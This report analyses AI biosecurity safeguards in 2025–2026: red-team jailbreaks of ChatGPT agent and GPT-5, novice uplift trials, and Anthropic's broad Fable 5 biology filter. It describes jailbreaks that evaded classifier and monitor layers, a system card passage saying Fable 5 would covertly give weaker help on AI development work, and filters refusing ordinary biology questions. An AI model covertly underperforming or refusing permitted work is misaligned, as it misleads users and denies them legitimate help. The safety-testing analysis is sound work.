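Sixteen red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked ChatGPT agent with early versions of its filters switched on. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions, including 110 in which they believed they had obtained something unsafe. The other 69 seemed safe to them but worth a second look, and in 25 of those the agent's responses were needlessly cautious. Each submission came with a checklist of dangerous content based on OpenAI's study of how attacks would proceed, and 16 submissions exceeded the company's internal limit.

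OpenAI says that before the launch it either patched each of these 16 cases or decided on review that the content was allowed. It did not say how many fell into each group, which matters because a patch means the filter had failed, while allowing the content means the checklist was too strict or the rules too loose. OpenAI also did not publish the limit, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the 16 cases were.

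The UK AI Security Institute tested the system more deeply, starting in May 2025 with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing.

The institute had advantages that a real attacker would lack. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute's testers could read the monitor's written reasoning and the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and they could use versions of the model without some of its guardrails. OpenAI also switched off account bans for them. The collaboration, which continued through the launch of GPT-5 in August, produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the faults were in the product,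 such as routes by which harmful content could enter or leave without moderation, and better classifiers would not have fixed them.

According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger at the end. By then, finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they found one. That conclusion holds only if bans are quick and hard to evade, which makes the ban system an essential part of the defence. The institute could not test the speed and strength of bans directly while they were off.

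FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some layers of the safeguards but not all. Its main concern was that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It also saw a benefit in this design, because a monitor with access to the reasoning can use the model's interpretation of the user's intent. FAR.AI concluded that the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

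Finding and patching seven attacks does not reveal how many remain. If software testers find seven bugs in the first month and none in the next three, the product is probably in better shape, but if they stop testing after the seventh, nobody can tell whether it is. OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover more universal jailbreaks after the launch. It argued that finding one would be difficult, that the search might get the attacker banned, and that the company could respond quickly once a jailbreak became public.

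### The novice quiz

OpenAI also tested whether the agent, with its safeguards on, would help the people its threshold concerns. Experienced red teamers without a biosafety background did most of the groundwork by trying out the test method. A contractor then recruited people trained in science or engineering but not in biology. After at least a day of practice with the agent, each participant took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and one with ChatGPT agent as well. The quizzes had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax, and graders gave partial credit for specificity and completeness.

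| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points (−3 to +15) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points (−13 to +11) |

The ranges in the last column are rough 95% intervals, calculated from OpenAI's averages and margins as if the groups were independent. The agent's effect on quiz scores remains uncertain. On abrin, for example, it may have added as much as 15 points or nothing.

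OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. The published margins imply a standard deviation of about 23 points for abrin and 27 for anthrax, so an effect of 0.6 means a gain of roughly 14 points for abrin or 16 for anthrax. The effects OpenAI observed work out to about 0.26 for abrin and −0.03 for anthrax.

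The company then tested whether the true effect was larger than 0.6 and found no support for this, with p-values of 0.95 for the abrin quiz and 0.99 for the anthrax quiz. Failing to show a large effect does not by itself show that the effect is small, but a p-value of 0.95 for "larger than 0.6" corresponds to about 0.05 for "smaller than 0.6". By the usual standard, the abrin result only just rules out a large effect, while the anthrax result rules it out comfortably. Neither result rules out a moderate effect. If the agent added 7 or 8 points, half of what the study was designed to detect, a test of this size would miss it more often than not.

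A study with this much statistical power can reassure people that the guarded agent does not turn a novice into a competent student of these topics within an hour. It provides little evidence about the danger OpenAI described, in which someone returns to the model for weeks. The topics also matched that danger poorly, since abrin is a poison and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, while OpenAI had built its study of attacks around a respiratory virus. Yet the company cited the quiz as its reason for believing that users could not gain much by collecting harmless-looking details a little at a time, which an hour is too short to test.

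The quiz also had no group using the agent without safeguards. Anthropic's small study of planning included a group with an unguarded model, so it could at least show whether the guarded model helped less. OpenAI's result is equally consistent with filters that worked well and with a model that had little to offer on these quizzes. Laboratory trials, in which novices attempt the physical work, come closer to testing what novices can actually do with a model's help.

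### Praise, criticism and the problem of o3

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for publishing so much about its tests. She presented the approach as a model for other developers. But she wrote that the real test would be how the protections performed in use. She asked how well the categories would withstand jailbreaking, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it would notice an attacker.

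Critics had the same questions but were less willing to wait for answers. They doubted that bans would stop a determined person, who could open more accounts. They pointed out that because OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities its testers found, nobody outside the company knew how hard it would be to find another. OpenAI had described its protections against model theft only in general terms and had not said whether they met the framework's standard for a High model. It also had not said what test result would have concerned it, so readers could not connect the scores to the decision.

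Most of this criticism is compatible with Teran's praise, which was mainly for the decision and the openness, while the critics attacked the evidence that the safeguards worked. OpenAI's measures to stop banned users from returning partly answer the criticism of bans, but it published no results for them. The criticism of the evidence is largely right. OpenAI claimed that with the safeguards in place users "cannot cause severe harm" through the routes it had studied, but a one-hour quiz, 40 hours of outside testing and seven repaired attacks together cannot establish that.

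The hardest criticism to answer is that if OpenAI could not rule out that ChatGPT agent was dangerous, it could not rule it out for o3 either, since the two models scored about the same on most tests. SecureBio later measured o3 at 42% on a set of virology questions, while human experts averaged 22.6% on questions from the set chosen to suit their own fields. OpenAI had voluntarily put a monitor on o3. But by placing the model below High in April, the company avoided having to write a Safeguards Report and show that the protection was sufficient.

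### High as the default, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's treatment of its next major model, GPT-5, makes the o3 decision look even stranger. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, SecureBio found its reasoning version broadly similar to o3 in biology, a little better on some tests and a little worse on others. OpenAI had placed o3 below the High threshold in April, but it treated the new model as High and applied the full set of safeguards. It gave as its main reason "organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

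This suggests that by August the designation no longer depended closely on a particular model's test results. OpenAI had already built the monitors, trained reviewers and set up a process, and applying them to one more model was easier than arguing that it could do without them. It reused the agent's filters for GPT-5 without testing them again separately. Keeping an existing safeguard is a much smaller decision than building one, which helps explain how a precaution can become routine even when nobody has shown that it is needed.

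GPT-5 raised a new problem because it was the first High model that OpenAI offered to outside developers for use in their own products. A dangerous question might come from the developer or from one of the developer's thousands of customers, and OpenAI cannot easily tell which. OpenAI introduced a label that developers can attach to each end user, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole product. If dangerous requests keep coming from a product without these labels, OpenAI recommends adding them and may withdraw access from a developer who declines. OpenAI has agreed not to keep any of the model's replies to some customers, but it still screens those replies as the model produces them.

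Testers attacked this version too:

- Nineteen biologists reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that three contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.
- On a public platform run by the security company Gray Swan, 277 of 28,367 attempts succeeded, or just under 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 of them and found that the monitor would have stopped 58. It put the other two down to grading errors.
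- FAR.AI found one possible way past every layer in 80 hours, but it made the model's answers much worse.
- The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that evaded every layer, which OpenAI was still patching when it published the results.

The institute succeeded only weeks after OpenAI had patched the seven earlier attacks, so other attacks were still possible. The other results support OpenAI's view that the monitor catches most of what gets past the model's training. They are slightly less reassuring than they look, because in two of the four cases OpenAI was estimating how its monitor would have handled attacks not designed to evade it.

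OpenAI's reasoning had hardly changed by the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* of 3 September 2026. The company again treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, although it had by then run laboratory studies with earlier models. It wrote that further laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion. For the time being, it relied on four written tests, with thresholds set at the level of strong human experts.

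| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Failed published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Failed unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests. On tacit knowledge, it is above only because the company treats every refusal as a correct answer. This is cautious, but it means that better refusal training can raise a model's estimated danger. OpenAI recognized this, and attributed most of the large jumps in the adjusted scores to Astra's training rather than to new ability. It was also considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because models may have become too good at them for the scores to be informative. Astra did not exceed the threshold on any of the tests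 for the Critical level, which concerns help for experts with new threats.

The safeguards had meanwhile become stricter. OpenAI trained Astra to follow more cautious biology rules in situations it classifies as high risk, and kept the monitors and bans. In OpenAI's own test of the model without its filters, Astra handled 99.8% of the most severe biological requests safely, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1%.

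## Experiments on whether AI models help novices in biology

When Anthropic and OpenAI switched on their filters, nobody had completed a large trial of whether a chatbot helps novices do laboratory work. One began on 26 June 2025, five weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4 and three weeks before that of ChatGPT agent. The other laboratory studies of the period were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares human trials, lists one by Anthropic with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten, which favoured the AI group but was too small to be conclusive.

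### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and that none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial roughly measured the help that classifiers were meant to block.

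Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

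So few people finished that this comparison is not very informative. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate from 6.6% to under 2% or raised it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate to about 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect nearly two times in three.

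Most of the secondary measures, however, favored the AI group, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

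The researchers then split four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody can complete a late step without the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start of a task can carry through to the end. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. The model estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but the trial can't rule out that it gave none.

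### Computer-based tasks, where AI helped much more

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems that involved no laboratory work. Some participants had up to 13 hours for a task. Novices with AI did better than those with only the internet on seven of the eight sets, and their average accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5%. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, while experts working without AI scored 22.2%.

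The study's headline result is that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracy percentages is closer to 3.5. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, objects that 17% accuracy is still a low level of competence and that the study required no laboratory work.

The one exception was a long virology design task, on which the AI group scored 53.4% and the control group 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made no difference because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. Both problems make the result hard to interpret, which is unfortunate because a long design task resembles a weapons project more closely than a quiz does.

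Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards barely hinder such use. This is weak evidence about the new filters because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, then the only Claude model with ASL-3 classifiers. People who reported no difficulty may also never have asked for anything a filter was supposed to block.

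### Why the results differ

Knowing the answer to a question about a laboratory procedure doesn't mean being able to carry the procedure out. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong, and unlike the experts who write test questions, they may not know what to ask.

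Many people also used the models poorly. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask a model what has gone wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often beat novices who had access to them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. More practice might close some of this gap, although heavier users in the Active Site trial were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

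A later analysis of the same trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that the models were more responsible for participants' failures than they first appeared. It re-examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set and then assemble them by hand. According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right fragments but only 12 completed the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

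The notebooks showed that many participants had requested several fragments, including wrong ones, and 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four had the right fragments but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41% instead of 21%. The higher figure may somewhat overstate novices' lab skill, since people who chose correctly were perhaps also more careful at the bench. Still, many of the failures came from decisions made at a computer, where better models should help most.

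Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning similar DNA work from start to finish, gives some reason for caution. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and left 14 of 50 planning tasks unsolved after ten attempts at each. Its plans usually failed because they omitted checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely but a novice would not know to add, and rarely because the model lacked basic knowledge. Both findings can be true, because choosing from a given set of fragments is much easier than planning the whole procedure.

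Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. A researcher who helped run the Active Site trial wrote that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year (METR, 2026). Developers launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work, and when the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic was already selling Claude Opus 4.6. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year, rather than for every release, to check what the quicker tests measure.

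These differences make it risky to compare uplift figures across studies, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns. For example, the upper limit of 2.62 from the laboratory study compares rates of success at physical tasks, while the 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial for Opus 4 compares marks for a written plan. A model could easily double someone's marks without doubling their chance of success in the laboratory.

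### What Anthropic says about its 2026 models

Anthropic's statements about uplift became stronger during 2026. In February, its *Risk Report* (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, and judged the overall risk from known types of weapon to be "very low but not negligible". In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that it was difficult to say "with full confidence" whether a model had crossed the novice threshold, and it treated Mythos 5 as if it had. By August, Anthropic was saying that Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model sold with stricter safeguards, "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor.

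The human tests behind these statements mostly involved people with doctorates.

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, laboratory protocol for a known virus | 12 biologists with the model, 6 with the internet only | An average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18 with the model, and no complete protocol |
| Mythos Preview, attack planning | 10 biologists with the model | No plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed |
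| Mythos 5, attack planning | 5 teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Mythos 5, new chemical agents | 7 chemists with the model, 3 with the internet only | Significant uplift over the internet-only group |
| Mythos 5, defence against a crop disease | 6 biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Two of three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams |

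The crop exercise was Anthropic's strongest single piece of evidence that the model could replace scarce expertise. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. However, every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how the non-specialists would have done without it, and three teams in each group are too few to show that specialist knowledge no longer matters.

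Anthropic reported that people using Mythos Preview did significantly better in the protocol trial than those with only the internet. The company had set a mean of fewer than 1.8 critical errors as the threshold for a notable result, and the Mythos Preview group's mean was well above that. A single critical error would have made the whole procedure fail. Anthropic added that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

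Anthropic also ran automated tests, in which Mythos 5 scored 56% on the virology questions with images, far above the expert average, and 77% and 91% on the two long virology tasks. These scores and the human trials are good evidence that the model knows a great deal and saves trained people time. They are weaker evidence that it would help a novice, because the specialists who tested Mythos 5 found that its protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them, and that it recovered poorly when someone pointed out a mistake.

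In an outside review of Anthropic's later judgment on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the company already treats several of its models as able to help novices and therefore focuses on whether they can replace or speed up experts. The reviewers asked for larger human trials and independent risk assessments. Anthropic's approach is reasonable for deciding which safeguards to add next, but it doesn't settle whether the models help novices. A company that has assumed a model crosses a threshold has little commercial reason to pay for a trial that might show otherwise. Anthropic did say in April 2026 that it was supporting longer studies of laboratory skill.

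The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus, without doing any laboratory work. The trial was designed to show whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models already available, but its results were not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models were still at an early stage in November 2026.

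### Whether the 2025 precaution was justified

Sceptics can make a strong case from the Active Site trial. It used the models that had worried the companies, with the classifiers off, and novices with AI did not complete the central tasks more often than novices without it. Even the more favourable pooled estimate suggests only a modest benefit, with anything above about 2.6-fold unlikely. Sceptics can therefore argue that the filters of 2025 cost money and blocked some legitimate questions to suppress an ability that was weak or absent. METR's essay supports part of this argument, concluding that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests.

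Defenders reply that the companies had to decide before these results existed, and that their policy was to act when they could not rule out the danger. The forecasts collected for the trial support this defense. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, so the best available opinion in mid-2025 was that AI would more than double a novice's chances. The forecasts were too high, which is a reason to trust expert intuition less next time, but that doesn't make the earlier caution unreasonable.

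The two sides also disagree about how much protection a lack of laboratory experience provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells with no teacher. But they did so with ordinary websites and videos, which weakens the case for filtering chatbots. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case is similarly limited as evidence that chatbots help, because he did this before today's chatbots existed.

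METR's essay defends early deployment on more practical grounds. Classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to show danger will not have them ready. Early use also helps the company find faults and reduce false positives. The essay treats when to start building safeguards and when they must work reliably as separate questions, and this argument is stronger on the first. A company could have built and tested its classifiers in 2025 without applying them to every customer.

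Models have become stronger since the filters were introduced, which supports keeping the filters more than it supports the original decision to introduce them. According to WDBO, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. That statement concerned experts, whereas the safeguards on those models were mostly meant to stop novices. The Active Site trial remains the best evidence on novices, and it can neither confirm nor rule out a moderate effect.

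The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. Better trials could therefore narrow the dispute, but they would have to be large. Because only 6.6% of unaided novices finished, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Unless a company states beforehand how small an effect would be acceptable, it could justify its filters indefinitely by saying that it "cannot rule out" an effect.

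## Claude Fable 5 and the cost of blocking ordinary biology questions, June to September 2026

Nobody knows how much a model would help an attacker, so it is unclear how much a filter should block. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons.

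### Why the filter was so wide

At launch, Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It had begun to worry about well-resourced attackers as well as novices, and its models had become better at real scientific work. For example, the model underlying Fable 5 beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained it for this task. The virus is used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

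A filter that looks for talk of weapons cannot stop a trained attacker who asks the same questions as a gene therapist. Anthropic illustrates the overlap with captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company did not yet have a classifier that could precisely separate harmful questions from legitimate ones, so it blocked almost the whole subject. It expected to frustrate legitimate users and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. It said the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months.

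That defence is reasonable, but the wide filter also suited Anthropic's business. The company could start selling Fable 5 to programmers and office workers immediately, while the unfinished classifier mainly hindered biologists. A developer that has promised not to release a model without adequate safeguards can keep that promise with crude safeguards, which usually cost less than a delay.

A fallback is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, along with a notice that the model has changed. But one flag can affect more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back, and that the flagged message may then set off the filter again. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

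To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model replies. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a student who uploads 200,000 tokens of lecture notes and is blocked by mistake could pay about $2 without getting a reply.

### How many sessions the filters affected

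According to Anthropic's launch announcement, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions in early data involved a fallback. This figure combined the biology and chemistry filter with those for cybersecurity and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). The biology and chemistry filter alone must have affected a smaller share, which the announcement did not give.

Other accounts differ because they count different things. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported the 95% as a share of cases rather than sessions. This matters because a session can contain many requests. If sessions averaged 20 requests and each affected session had one fallback, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would affect only 0.25% of requests.

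Outside testers found higher rates because their tests contain more science than ordinary traffic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, most of them science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

A much lower figure, about 0.03% of traffic, concerns a separate limit on requests to help develop frontier AI models, not biology. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card passage that contains the figure.

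These numbers can all be true. A programmer might use Fable 5 for weeks without seeing a fallback, while a virologist would see one on almost every question, so the average over all sessions doesn't describe either person's experience well.

### The complaints

Users reported that harmless requests triggered the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The over-blocking became a running joke, and The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* quoted one observer as saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

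The angriest protests were about Fable 5's limit on AI development, not its blocking of biology questions. Fortune (2026) traced the backlash, which began within hours of the release, to a paragraph in the 319-page system card, according to which Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with such work without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and now shows users when these requests trigger a fallback.

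The biology filter had been visible from the start, and Anthropic left it in place for another two months, so complaints did not force the company to change the filter immediately. It is hard to tell how much they mattered after that, partly because the US government also restricted the model that summer. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* describes an export ban on Fable 5, tied to cybersecurity concerns, that the Trump administration lifted after several weeks.

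### The August rewrite

Anthropic switched to a new biology classifier on 6 August 2026, first on its own products and later on the cloud services that resell its models. In the company's tests, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

Anthropic started with the classifier's constitution, the written list of forbidden and allowed content. Over several weeks, it rewrote the list to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised list, retrained the classifier and checked the result.

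The wording of the list affects which questions the classifier flags. Suppose, hypothetically, that the old list treats any question about how an infection develops as suspect. The classifier would give a high score to a patient's question about why her white blood cell count is still high a week after pneumonia. The new list allows people to ask about their own test results, and the training data now includes thousands of such questions marked as harmless, alongside questions about growing the bacterium that are still marked as forbidden. After retraining, the classifier gives the patient's question a low score, but a request for growing conditions should score as high as before.

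| Type of request | At launch in June | After the August update |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday health questions and school biology | Mostly sent to the older model | Mostly answered by Fable 5 |
| Clinical questions from health professionals | Mostly sent to the older model | Answered more often |
| Virology, toxicology, drug and molecular design | Sent to the older model | Still mostly sent to the older model |
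| Clearly harmful requests | Blocked | Blocked |

By August the older model used for fallbacks was Claude Opus 5 rather than Opus 4.8, so the remaining fallbacks also disadvantaged users less. Anthropic still did not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. It also kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocked some questions that were probably harmless in case some of them were harmful.

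In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, applied the same figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the August description, 1,000 fallbacks at launch would have become about 150, including every professional question still blocked, so at least 85% of the original fallbacks would have involved questions that the new filter allows. The September description does not support that conclusion because it excludes blocked research questions.

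Neither announcement gives a miss rate, the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier lets through. In August, Anthropic wrote only that it had verified the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, and "generally" could fit a miss rate of 1% or 20%.

Anthropic counts a flag as a "false positive" only when the content falls outside the area that the classifier is supposed to block, and that area includes dual-use research. When the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about virology, it has worked as intended and the company records no error. This helps explain how Anthropic could say in September that biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, even though professional biologists still could not use the model for their work.

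### An access programme for biologists

Anthropic planned to vet these researchers instead of filtering their questions. At the June launch, it promised that some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the biology and chemistry filter. This took longer than promised, and Anthropic announced on 27 August that it had enrolled its first participants. The same announcement offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists would still be limited to the Opus models.

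In September Anthropic named the programme the Life Sciences Verification Program and introduced a successor model for it, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. The terms were somewhat stricter than in June, when the plan had been to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards altogether. Participants would now get safeguards designed for professional research. At first only a set of US organisations had access to the model, with wider enrolment to follow. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the version released in November, invites life scientists to apply.

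Researchers outside the programme lacked access to substantial capabilities. When Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets, a first step in developing many drugs, nearly 50% of the designs worked in laboratory tests across 12 targets, compared with the usual 10% to 15%.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) makes the general case for this approach, arguing that filtering by content is fundamentally ill-suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. It proposes checks modelled on those banks use against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their staff, and the developer would screen outputs and watch for suspicious patterns of use.

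Checking people solves the vaccine researcher's problem, which no change to the list could do. It does little for an independent researcher or a student at a small foreign university, who may have nobody to vouch for them. Credentials are also weak evidence of good intentions. According to CBS News, the users Anthropic reported blocking in September over possible weapons work were scientists.

### A thousand harmless users for nine dangerous ones

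Even a very accurate filter will stop far more harmless people than dangerous ones, because dangerous people are so rare. Suppose that ten of every million conversations are dangerous. A filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest:

$$10 \times 0.9 = 9 \qquad\qquad 999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000$$

In this invented example, the filter stops 1,009 conversations, and fewer than 1% of them are dangerous. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only nine harmless conversations in a million, about 110 times lower than its current rate. Any filter against a rare danger has this problem. Fable 5's launch filter, which blocked almost all biology by design, had it in an extreme form.

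A filter can be worth its cost even if few of its flags are correct. If each wrongful stop costs a user $5 worth of time, a thousand of them cost $5,000, or about $555 for each dangerous conversation stopped. If a biological catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the filter pays for itself as long as stopping one dangerous conversation lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 180 million.

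Biologists have good reason to distrust this calculation. The imagined damage is so large that the calculation would justify almost any filter, however clumsy. The $5 figure also leaves out the research that the filter delays. If a useful drug arrives a year late as a result, the loss is many times larger and falls on patients who never used the model.

In practice, the pressure on a company comes from the thousand harmless users, who know that the filter stopped them and complain, post screenshots or move to a competitor. Anthropic asks them to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow the filter. Hardly anyone who obtains dangerous help will report that the filter should have stopped them. Nobody complains about a prevented attack either, and the company often cannot be sure that a blocked user meant harm.

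Benchmarks, which customers use to compare models, add to the imbalance. Vals AI published one set of scores for Fable 5 that counted every refusal as a failure. In two of the tests in its launch comparison for Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. These tests give no points for refusing to help an attacker, so a broad filter can only lower a model's score.

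### Better engineering or a retreat

None of this means that Anthropic weakened its protection in August. A company can reduce false positives by making the classifier less sensitive, which also lets more dangerous requests through. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) reports this trade-off for another biology filter, whose strictest setting resisted jailbreaks better but flagged more harmless requests. Alternatively, the company can teach the classifier to tell the two kinds of request apart, and then it need not give up any protection. Users would have no way of telling which it had done:

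| Filter, per million conversations | Harmless users stopped | Dangerous conversations caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 9 |
| Retrained to tell requests apart better | 150 | 9 |
| Made less sensitive | 150 | 8 |

Both new filters get rid of 850 complaints. The less sensitive one also raises the number of dangerous conversations that get through from one to two, and nobody outside the company would notice the increase.

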